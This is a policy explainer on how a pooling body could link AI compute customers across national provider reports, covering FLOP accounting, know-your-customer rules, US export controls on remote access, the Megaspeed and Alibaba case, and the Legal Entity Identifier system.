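# Common entity identifiers for linking compute customers across national reports

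## Why pooled compute reports need a common way to name the customer

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Many AI developers rent it from cloud and data-centre companies, and in recent years researchers and some governments have looked to those companies for information about who is building large models. One idea is a reporting duty that would require each provider (a company that operates or rents out the machines) to tell its government which customers use very large amounts. If several countries imposed this duty and passed the reports to one international agency, a pooling body, the agency could add up a developer's use across borders. But a developer can buy compute under its own name in one country, through a subsidiary in a second and through a middleman in a third. The agency's totals will be too low unless it can link all three purchases to the same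 developer.

No organisation pools national compute reports, so the evidence on how one might recognise the same customer across them comes from neighbouring fields: finance, company registers, export controls and research on matching records.

### Training runs and how to count them

During a training run, a model learns from a large body of data. Software repeatedly feeds the data through the model and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, on thousands of chips working together. The developer then refines the model on smaller data sets and puts it to use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) regard the main training stage as especially practical to monitor because it needs so much compute.

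The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a quantity of work and FLOP per second a speed. The total for a rented cluster is a simple product:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Heim and colleagues equate 10²⁶ FLOP with around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That chip count looks high. At the H100's rated peak of about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A discrepancy of this size would matter to a pooling body, because two providers could report quite different amounts of compute for the same chips and hours unless they agreed on the peak speed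 and utilisation to assume.

Providers already have most of the inputs because they bill by the chip-hour. They can also measure compute use more directly, from on-chip counters, power draw or network traffic.

### Why governments turn to providers

Most frontier AI development happens inside private companies, and authorities often depend on what those companies choose to tell them. Compute providers are a second source of information. There are far fewer providers with enough chips for a large training run than AI companies, and each provider serves several developers and can cut off a customer. Heim and colleagues see four roles for providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by refusing service. Keeping records is the easiest, since providers collect the data anyway. The arrangement is weakest where a developer owns its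 data centres, as Google does, because the provider and customer are then the same company, which has an obvious interest in making the two accounts match.

To keep useful records, a provider has to know who its customer is. Banks have long had this duty, called know-your-customer (KYC). They must identify the client, verify the details, find out who owns the client, monitor the account and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the same of compute providers. The checks would start at a threshold in FLOP, initially set near the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so that they would affect only a handful of customers. Providers would track accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer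 who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Their list of details to collect includes proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members. The three items that matter here are the company's name, a unique identifier "where applicable" (they suggest a tax number), and the beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control the company.

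US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim warn that a developer could split up its compute use in the same way. They expect ordinary fraud controls to find a single customer behind several accounts at one provider. Finding one across providers would require companies to share information, which competition law may restrict. As one remedy, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their customer lists share without revealing the rest. In its basic form, the technique finds only exact matches. It would catch a customer listed under the same tax number on both lists, but miss one listed as a parent company on one and a subsidiary on the other.

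A year later Heim and colleagues listed the splitting of workloads among the main unsolved technical problems. They write that a single provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it sees all of them. But when the work is spread over several providers, nobody holds the combined data. They call for standard, aggregated reporting across providers, and for work on reliably tying cloud accounts to real people and organisations.

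They also give a reason not to worry too much about developers splitting runs. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and few providers are large enough to take a share. This argument is good for a tenfold run, but a run at twice the threshold can be split into three pieces that each fall below it. The developer could even use one provider for all three if the accounts were in the names of different companies.

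### What providers must report in late 2026

The broadest American scheme appears never to have become law. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule on cloud providers' duty to verify their customers' identity and on the use of their services to train large AI models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, the rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. In March 2025 a policy archive still listed the rule as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI that called for the reporting of foreign training runs.

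Instead, export controls make companies look closely at some customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes KYC checks against unauthorised remote access one of the conditions for certain chip exports to China. A much wider control followed in November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls had not previously stopped a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips themselves would need a licence. Now anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide significant compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company is covered if it or its ultimate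 parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so data centres have to examine direct and indirect ownership.

The November rule adds up compute in a limited way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of chip capacity, or roughly 760 H100s. The total covers one data centre, or several "linked" ones that share resources as a unified whole. A customer who rents from five unconnected companies would not clearly be covered. The rule also measures the capacity on offer rather than the computation performed, which is what a training threshold measures.

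None of these rules requires a provider to routinely report all its large customers. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models set FLOP thresholds, but they place the duties on developers.

No one combines different providers' records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main limitation of these records is that each provider's data cover only its own customers, and a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work across other providers or countries.

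Several proposed international bodies would come close to filling the gap. Egan and Heim suggested an intergovernmental organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards for national governments to adopt. Such a body would align rules and share information about risks, but it would not hold a joint file of customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global compute supply registry that reports to an international body, but the registry would record the production and sale of chips. Identifying who later rents time on them would fall to KYC, which the paper lists as a separate mechanism.

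*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries in which data-centre operators record each workload, its size, and the model and project it belongs to. The paper says that operators could probably falsify a registry with so little detail, and that know-your-customer (KYC) rules, though a step towards such a registry, are unlikely to work for international verification. In that setting, states are checking on each other and a government may itself be hiding something. Pooling KYC-based reports is more plausible among governments that broadly trust each other's reporting and worry about companies. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), international verifiers would probably need access to the compute that countries report, so even a stricter regime might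 start from records of this kind.

### What one pooled record might contain

A usable report could be short. Five fields would let a pooling body add up use by customer and by period.

| Field | Content | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that files the report | One provider may file through several national companies |
| Customer | The company that holds the account | It may not be the organisation that runs the work |
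| Place | The country where the machines stand | The customer's home country may be a different one |
| Period | Start and end of the use | Reports from different countries may cover different months |
| Amount | FLOP, with the chip-hours behind the figure | Providers may assume different utilisation |

The place field can lead to double counting. If a provider from one country runs machines in a second for a customer from a third, and two of those governments collect the report, the pooling body will count the same chips twice. The period matters because a developer can train a model in stages, moving from one provider to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute, so that someone can notice a rate of use typical of a very large run before any single account reaches the threshold.

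Even a correct total for a customer gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. According to Egan and Heim, developing a model, including failed attempts and trial runs, can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer with 3×10²⁶ FLOP on its account may therefore have trained no model with more than 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP. The total is still a reason to ask how large the customer's runs were.

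The fields also differ in reliability. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on hardware and hours, but could fake much of the information about who they are. A pooling body must sort the amounts by customer before it can add them up, so its totals depend on the less reliable field.

### Names, identifiers and links

Three different things can go into the customer field or be attached to it, and people often talk as if they were one.

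Companies choose their own names, so two companies can share a name, and a single company can change its name, shorten it or write it in another alphabet.

An identifier is a code that an issuer gives to exactly one company, such as a tax number or a number in a company register. If the same code from the same issuer appears in two reports, the customer is the same, however its name is spelled. Two different codes are much weaker evidence that the customers are different, because tax offices in two countries may each have given a number to the same company.

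A link states how two companies already known to be distinct are related, such as that the first owns the second, appoints its board, or buys compute on its behalf. A link needs a type, a date because companies change hands, and a source because somebody has to vouch for it. Identifiers don't contain links, so even if every company had a perfect code, a parent and its subsidiary would have different codes, and the reports on them would stay separate until someone supplied the link.

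### The Alder example

Take a fictional developer, Alder. It has many shareholders, none with more than 10%. Alder carries out a training run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP through five accounts in five countries, each with 4×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 15,000 H100s for 90 days on the assumptions above. (Whether a run divides so neatly is a technical question of its own.)

| Account | Holder of the account | Tie to Alder |
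|---|---|---|
| (a) | Alder itself | The same company |
| (b) | A subsidiary | Alder owns all of it |
| (c) | A company 40% owned by a firm in which Alder holds 60% | Alder appoints most of the company's board |
| (d) | A shell company, with little or no business of its own | A nominee holds the shares on Alder's behalf |
| (e) | A reseller, which buys compute and sells it on | Alder is its customer |

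In the example, the pooling body acts when one developer's total passes an aggregation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure before it was revoked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, also uses it, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California counts compute per model, while the pooling body counts it per developer.

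Governments also have to choose a reporting floor, the amount of compute below which a provider need not report a customer. In the example, the floor is low enough that all five providers file reports. If the floor were 10²⁶, a natural choice for a scheme that assesses each provider separately, none of them would file, and the pooling body would have nothing to match.

As it is, the pooling body receives five reports that list five different customers, each at 40% of the threshold. It has to link at least three of them to get a total above the threshold (1.2×10²⁶), since two come to only 8×10²⁵. Accounts (a) and (b) are easy to link because they belong to a company and its wholly owned subsidiary. To notice Alder, the body has to establish at least one of the harder ties: control without a majority of the shares, ownership behind a nominee, or a contract with a reseller.

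## Customer, reseller and end user

In the Alder example, the provider behind account (e) can file a truthful report that never mentions Alder. The provider's customer is the reseller, which signed the contract and pays the bills, and the provider may not know who logs in to the machines. A government could reasonably use "customer" to mean any of several organisations, and whether the report is good enough depends on which one it means.

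### Who takes part in a purchase of compute

| Party | Definition | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract holder, or compute customer | The company that holds the contract or account with the provider | The provider's own files |
| Payer | The company whose money settles the bill | Bank records, part of which the provider sees |
| Reseller | A company that buys compute from a provider and sells it on | The reseller's contracts with its own customers |
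| End user | The organisation that runs work on the machines, whoever holds the contract | Login records, and whatever the contract holder declares |
| Developer | The organisation that directs a training run and controls the resulting model | Agreements about the model, which a provider rarely sees |

A laboratory that rents chips in its own name, pays from its own bank account and trains its own model is the contract holder, payer, end user and developer, so defining "customer" by any of these roles identifies the same entity.

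Paying is often the first role that a separate organisation takes on. A parent company may pay for its subsidiary, or an investor may cover a young company's bill. The provider can see which bank account the money comes from, so payment is a useful but weak clue. A research council that pays for compute at thirty universities does not direct their training runs, but a pooling body that grouped accounts by payer would count the universities as one very large developer.

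A provider knows most about the contract holder and least about the developer. But the pooling body needs to identify the developer, because it compares the developer's total with the aggregation threshold.

The supply side can also involve several companies. One may own the building, another the servers, and a third may sell access to them. If all three file reports, the pooling body receives three reports of the same chip-hours. A landlord who supplies only space, power and cooling usually can't say what the chips are doing, so it makes most sense to require reports from the company that operates the servers or rents out time on them.

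### Five arrangements that separate the roles

| Arrangement | Contract holder | End user | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's customer | Usually the reseller's customer |
| GPU marketplace | The marketplace or the renter, depending on the terms | The renter | Usually the renter |
| Managed training service | The service, if it rents its machines | The service | Usually the client |
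| Joint venture | The joint venture | The venture, or a partner whose staff do the work | Whoever controls the model |
| Contractor | The contractor | The contractor | The client |

A reseller's role is fairly clear, but its compute is hard to count. Suppose a reseller buys 6×10²⁵ FLOP from a provider, then sells 4×10²⁵ to Alder and 2×10²⁵ to someone else. If only the provider reports, Alder doesn't appear in the pool. If the reseller reports as well, Alder appears, but the pool total is 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, double the actual amount. The body can correct this if the provider marks the account as resale and the reseller cites that account in its own reports. The reseller should probably file directly with its government, since it has a commercial reason to hide its customer list from a provider that sells the same service. Resellers can also buy from other resellers, and bank supervisors have had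 the same problem with chains of cloud subcontractors.

A GPU marketplace is a website where owners of graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI models, offer machines by the hour. Some marketplaces buy the time and resell it. Others only connect renters with owners, so a renter who uses machines from fifty owners has fifty small contracts. Each contract may fall below the reporting threshold, and only the marketplace can see the total. Because this second type of marketplace, strictly speaking, neither operates computers nor rents them out, a reporting law would miss it unless the law expressly named marketplaces.

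The definition of "developer" is hard to apply to managed training services, where the client uploads data and chooses some settings, and the service runs the job and gives the client access to the finished model. The service is the end user, because its staff and software run the work. But the client decided what the model was for, while the service may keep the weights on its own machines, so it is unclear whether either organisation both directs the run and controls the model. One workable test is who may let others use the model. If the service needs the client's permission to do so, the client is the developer. If the service can offer the model to anyone without permission, a report should name both. Most of these jobs adapt an existing model and use little compute, so few would come near the threshold.

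It can be unclear whose total should include a joint venture's compute. Suppose two AI companies each own half of a venture that rents 8×10²⁵ FLOP. If the venture has its own researchers and keeps its own model, it is the developer, and its total stays below Alder's threshold of 10²⁶. If one partner supplies the researchers and keeps the weights, the run should be added to that partner's other runs. When outsiders can't tell which case applies, the pooling body could add the whole amount to both partners' totals. This counts the same compute twice, which is harmless if the body uses the totals only to decide whom to question. Accounting and company law also differ on whether an owner of half a company counts as its parent.

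A client is harder to identify behind a contractor that trains its model than behind a reseller. The contractor rents the chips, pays for them, runs the job and then hands over the weights. The provider's files all correctly identify the contractor, and neither company needs to own a share of the other. The only evidence of the client is a service agreement that the provider has never read. The contractor's engineers might instead work in the client's account. The provider's login records would then identify the contractor, while its contract would be with the client.

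A single customer field can't hold all this, so a report could have separate fields for the contract holder, end user and developer, and state who vouches for each. The provider would vouch for the contract holder. The contract holder would have to declare the end user and developer, and would be accountable if the declaration were false.

### The cloud-customer rule proposed in January 2024

The US Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal defined a "customer", in substance, as the person or company that contracts with a US cloud provider for an account. Providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign, then collect and check each one's name, address, contact details, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses it used to access the account. They would also have had to identify its beneficial owners. Providers would therefore have recorded the payer only as a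 detail about the customer.

The proposal delegated customer identification to foreign resellers, meaning foreign persons who opened an account to sell the service on. The US provider had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own customer identification programme, and had to end the relationship with any that did not. The provider would check the reseller's procedures, but the names of the reseller's customers would stay in the reseller's files. A pooling body that used only the provider's files would still not have found Alder behind account (e).

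A separate part of the proposal, on AI training, covered more than the parties to the contract. Providers would have had to report transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Resellers would have had to pass such information to the US provider. This wording would cover a contractor's foreign client, provided the provider or reseller knew about the client.

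The proposal based its training reports on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Its customer identification requirement was based on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. Commerce could in principle still finalize that requirement, but nobody has to comply with it today.

### The export rule of November 2026

The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is based on who benefits from the compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering direct or indirect access to significant computing power "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country. A Singapore company that rents chips on behalf of a parent in China is covered both because its ultimate parent is in a listed country and because the compute is for that parent. A contractor in Singapore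 with no Chinese owner could also be covered if its client is Chinese, depending on how broadly officials apply the word "for".

The threshold for "significant" compute, 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, is a sum of chip ratings. A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, which gives an H100 about 15,800. At 34% utilisation, the 760 or so H100s that reach the threshold would perform about 2×10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, one-fiftieth of the aggregation threshold in the Alder example. A developer would need some fifty separate data centres to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time while staying below the export threshold at each one. The low threshold therefore considerably discourages splitting a run across sites. It does not help with mistaken identity, because a data centre that fails to recognise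 the customer's parent will not count that customer's chips at all.

Capacity at "linked data centres" is added together. According to Morrison Foerster, sites that pool their work over a digital connection can count as linked. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider whether officials might treat the sites as one, and whether to separate the machines that serve customers from listed countries.

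The law firms' summaries allow two readings of the total. Morrison Foerster write of compute for "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries, whereas Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would alone. A data centre operator needs to know only each customer's country on the first reading, but on the second it has to know which customers belong to the same group. The pooling body has the same matching problem, but the operator faces it within one company's records.

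A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use when it makes the sale. US export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability of that use, and officials can infer it if a company consciously disregards the facts or wilfully avoids them. A company that never asks who is behind a large order is therefore taking a risk. If a data centre later begins to provide significant compute to a covered customer, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.

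The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect owners or controllers from the listed countries. This duty is broader than the licence test: a Chinese investor with a tenth of the shares would not make a company's ultimate parent Chinese, but the supplier is still supposed to identify the investor. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China places its screening duty on the "ultimate consignee", the party that receives the chips and controls remote access to them.

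The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are also exempt, so a data centre may have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

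The main objection so far concerns how the new rule treats earlier data-centre deals. The Bureau calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier deals significant but contestable. Operators that already serve covered customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also suggest that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity, and the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January. Any comments on the method would be the most useful to anyone designing a pooled system, because they may show what data centres say they can and cannot know about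 their customers.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how many companies can stand between a chip and its user. Reuters reviewed records of 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and AsiaOne published the agency's account as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The entries total about US$13.3 billion, but that sum includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, according to Reuters' list of the deals in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

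Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it took its present name in March 2023, and Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has owned all of it since that November. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded some of the largest hardware orders. Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the Chinese manufacturer Inspur, sold the hardware. The data centres belonged to other companies, and one agreement, with YTL DC South in Malaysia, covered 96 megawatts of capacity for seven years.

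Apex Enterprise Solutions, also of Singapore, is the recurring customer in these records. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that its immediate holding company is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding and its ultimate holding company is Alibaba Group Holding. One entry describes a US$445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules. Another describes a US$1.1 billion agreement that adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second).

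Both quantities match hardware orders. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips from Aivres. In July 2025 it also ordered 249 Nvidia GB300 modules. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, with a peak of about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, then 249 × 180 gives exactly 44,820 petaflops. This strongly suggests that Speedmatrix ordered the machines to serve Apex, but it does not prove that anyone delivered them. At 34% utilisation, the 249 racks could perform about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is more than the aggregation threshold in the Alder example. Five such racks would exceed the new export threshold.

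Nobody has publicly established who ran work on the machines. Reuters could not determine which transactions went through, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether the companies obtained any export licences they needed. The documents do not show that hardware reached China or indicate whether Chinese companies used it remotely. Until November, US rules did not fully cover renting chips abroad, so a Chinese company's use of a Malaysian data centre would not by itself have been smuggling.

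The accusations remain in dispute. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, which names companies that US exporters may supply only with a licence. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged in May that Alibaba may have paid for Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex.

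How much would better identifiers have helped? It depends on the connection.

| Connection | Public evidence | Would a company code or ownership record show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7Road International is now Megaspeed | Company register | Yes, a registration number that survives a change of name |
| Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed to Swiftdata | Company records | Yes, an ownership record |
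| Apex belongs to Alibaba | Company records | Yes, an ownership record |
| Apex buys compute from Megaspeed's group | Internal contracts and a security agreement | No, because neither side owns the other |
| Someone runs work on capacity that Apex bought | None | No |

Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, describe a June 2024 agreement in which Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex as security for its contractual obligations. Malaysian corporate records still showed the agreement as active in November 2026. Registers of such pledges exist to protect lenders, and an investigator who looks only at shareholders would miss them. In a pooled system, the connection between Apex and Speedmatrix would be much easier to find, because Megaspeed's group, as the provider, would have to report Apex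 as its customer. An ownership record would then link Apex to Alibaba.

Even so, the result might be the wrong developer. The name of Apex's immediate parent suggests a link to Alibaba's cloud business, which trains models and rents compute to other companies. If Apex bought capacity for that business to resell, the pooling body would add other developers' work to Alibaba's total.

Matching on country can also mislead. Alibaba Group Holding is a Cayman Islands company, so a register would list the Cayman Islands as its home. The November rule uses the location of a company's headquarters, which for Alibaba is Hangzhou. Names are even less reliable. The Entity List gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies, so matching on the alias would merge the two. The list also places a "PT Megaspeed International" under Malaysia, which may only be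 the country of an address. PT is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, and Reuters' records mention an Indonesian subsidiary.

The records also include about US$300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. If the Malaysian company had reported its Singapore affiliate as a customer, and the affiliate had reported Apex, the same machines could have been counted twice in the pool. An ownership record would have helped to prevent this by showing that the first report described a transfer within one group.

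Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Speedmatrix's order for the 249 modules was dated a month later and went to Aivres, a separate company. A supplier's list of barred customers is of limited use to other sellers unless they receive it and can tell which subsidiaries it covers.

### The Singapore server charges

A criminal case in Singapore concerns what buyers told their suppliers. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a director of a Singapore firm, the fifth person to be charged in the case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the charges are for fraud by false representation in the purchase of 917 servers. In July, prosecutors had added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and brought new ones against four companies. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips subject to US export controls (Hsiao, *Singapore files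 additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, 2026).

The charges are allegations and do not establish who eventually used the servers. When the case began in February 2025, prosecutors alleged that buyers had falsely assured suppliers that the machines would go only to the authorised end users. If that is right, the suppliers knew which companies they were selling to, and a standard code for each buyer would have added little. A code for the declared end user would have let a supplier confirm that the company existed, and perhaps notice that it was too new or too small to need so many servers. But it could not have shown where the servers went, because that would have required someone to check their serial numbers at the stated address.

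## The Legal Entity Identifier and other codes for a single company

A pooling body has to determine whether "Alder Ltd" in one country's report is the same company as "ALDER LIMITED" in another's before it can ask who controls that company. Financial regulators faced this problem in 2008 and created a code in response, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The LEI is the obvious candidate for the customer field in a compute report.

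### Origin and governance

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, other banks and their regulators struggled to add up how much each firm stood to lose. Lehman had traded through many subsidiaries in many countries, and no worldwide code identified them. The G20 governments backed a single code in 2011, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard for it, ISO 17442, in May 2012.

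Public authorities oversee the system but do not run it day to day. The Regulatory Oversight Committee (LEI ROC), whose members and observers are financial regulators and other public bodies from more than 50 countries, sets policy. Beneath it, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit founded in 2014, accredits the organisations that issue codes, sets technical rules and publishes all the records in one free database. Companies get their codes from these issuers. There were 40 in August 2026, including stock exchanges and data vendors, and Bloomberg was the largest, with nearly 500,000 codes.

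A company can move its code from one issuer to another and keep the same 20 characters. In spring 2026 the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs, and some 2,200 codes moved to a new Croatian issuer, Financijska agencija. The move probably caused some formal errors. In GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for July, the new issuer had the highest failure rate on three of the five checks that records failed most often. By August it no longer had the highest rate on any of the top five.

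In June, nine US financial agencies issued a joint rule choosing the LEI as their common standard for identifying companies (Federal Register, 2026). Some commenters objected that the standard depends on a foreign organisation and requires payments to it. The agencies replied that seven US authorities sit on the oversight committee. A government asked to join a compute scheme could raise the same objection. The reply would be weaker in that case because the committee is made up largely of financial regulators, who have no particular reason to care about AI developers.

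### The 20 characters

The documentation of *codes_iso_17442*, a small open-source program for checking LEIs, gives the code of the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) as 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24.

| Position | In the BBC's code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5493 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code |
| 5–6 | 00 | Reserved characters, set to zero |
| 7–18 | 0IBP32UQZ0KL | The string that belongs to this organisation alone |
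| 19–20 | 24 | Check digits |

ISO (2020) requires that a Legal Entity Identifier not reveal a company's country, industry or parent, so nothing in the code becomes false when the company moves or changes hands. The prefix identifies only the first issuer, which may since have transferred the record to another. Some codes, presumably early ones, have letters instead of the usual two zeros in positions 5 and 6, so a provider's software should not reject a code for lacking those zeros.

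The check digits guard against typing errors. docs.rs' *codes_iso_17442* quotes the rule from the standard, and for the BBC the calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the first 18 characters: 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. I becomes 18, B becomes 11, and so on, which gives 54930001811253230263502021.
3. Write 00 at the end and divide by 97. The remainder is 74.
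4. Subtract the remainder from 98. The result, 24, is the pair of check digits.

To test a finished code, a computer converts all 20 characters in the same way and divides the result by 97. A correctly formed code leaves a remainder of 1. If a clerk at a cloud company swaps the K and the L in the BBC's code, the remainder is 7, so the software can refuse the entry.

The check-digit test can't expose an invented code, because anyone can make up 18 characters and calculate the two check digits that follow. A provider therefore has to look the code up in GLEIF's database and compare the name there with the name on the contract.

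### From application to renewal

To get an LEI, Alder's subsidiary, the holder of account (b), must apply itself or explicitly permit someone else to apply for it. A provider therefore could not obtain codes for its customers without their permission. The subsidiary itself supplies its official name, headquarters address, legal address, the business register that lists it, and its number in that register, and certifies that these details are correct.

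The issuer then compares the details with a reliable source, usually the business register. For an organisation that appears in no register, the issuer may have to rely on private legal documents. Once satisfied, it assigns the code and publishes the record. In the United States an LEI costs about $50 to $100, and about the same each year after that. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each of Alder's five accounts would cost some $65 million. The LEI fee is too small to burden a large compute customer or to deter it from setting up shell companies.

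GLEIF appoints some firms as "validation agents", which can reuse checks they have already made on their own clients. One of them, eMudhra, will use its existing customer checks to help organisations obtain and maintain LEIs (Macdonald, 2026, *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*). A cloud provider with a legal duty to identify its customers might be able to take on the same role.

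Every year the company is supposed to confirm its details, and the issuer checks them again. If the company doesn't renew, its record becomes "lapsed", but the code still belongs to that company. An issuer may never reassign the code, even after the company has closed. A company that already has an LEI may not obtain a second. When one company absorbs another, the old record can include the reason it ended and the acquirer's LEI. A pooling body could use that entry to carry a developer's compute total across a merger.

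### Who cannot hold an LEI

Under ISO's definition, companies, partnerships, trusts, investment funds, government bodies and international organisations are eligible for a Legal Entity Identifier. Individuals are eligible only when acting in a business capacity, as sole traders do. However, commenters on the US rule said that sole proprietorships and general partnerships in certain states can't obtain one.

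For compute reports, the most important eligibility test is whether the customer can sign a contract in its own right. A university can hold an LEI, but a laboratory inside it usually can't, so two unrelated research groups in the same university would appear under one code. Researchers who informally pool their money to rent chips have no code unless they set up a legal body or one of them trades as a business.

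A foreign branch is legally part of its company, but under the 2020 edition of ISO's LEI standard, some international branches may have their own LEI. A company could therefore appear in two national reports under two valid codes. The pooling body would have to use the branch entries in the LEI data to link the two codes.

### The condition of the records in mid-2026

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted just over 3.1 million active codes at the end of June. Issuers had added about 92,000 in the previous three months. India had the most codes, with about 370,000, followed by the United States. Only a small fraction of the world's companies have a code, and codes are more common in finance, where rules often require firms to hold one. GLEIF's quarterly figures cover countries and legal types but not industries, so they cannot be used to work out how many AI developers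 have a code. A start-up that has raised money privately and trades no securities may never have needed one.

Only 62% of active codes were in good standing. The overall renewal rate was lower, at 57.1%, probably because it excludes codes less than a year old. Rates vary widely by country.

| Jurisdiction | Codes, roughly | Share not renewed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 101,000 | 97.8% |
| Belize | 1,000 | 79.6% |
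| Russia | 2,000 | 71.4% |
| Seychelles | 2,000 | 68.7% |
| Thailand | 2,000 | 65.6% |
| Japan | 13,000 | 10.2% |

If the Chinese rate applies to all of the country's codes, only about 2,200 are current. That would be a problem for a compute scheme, because many of the customers that interest export-control officials have Chinese parent companies. Belize and Seychelles have few codes, but both are popular places to register shell companies.

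LEI Worldwide, a company in the LEI business, calculated from GLEIF's April statistics that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed, against 22% in Germany and 15% in India. It attributes India's low figure to the central bank, which ties the code to companies' banking obligations. Firms seem to renew their LEIs when something they need depends on them.

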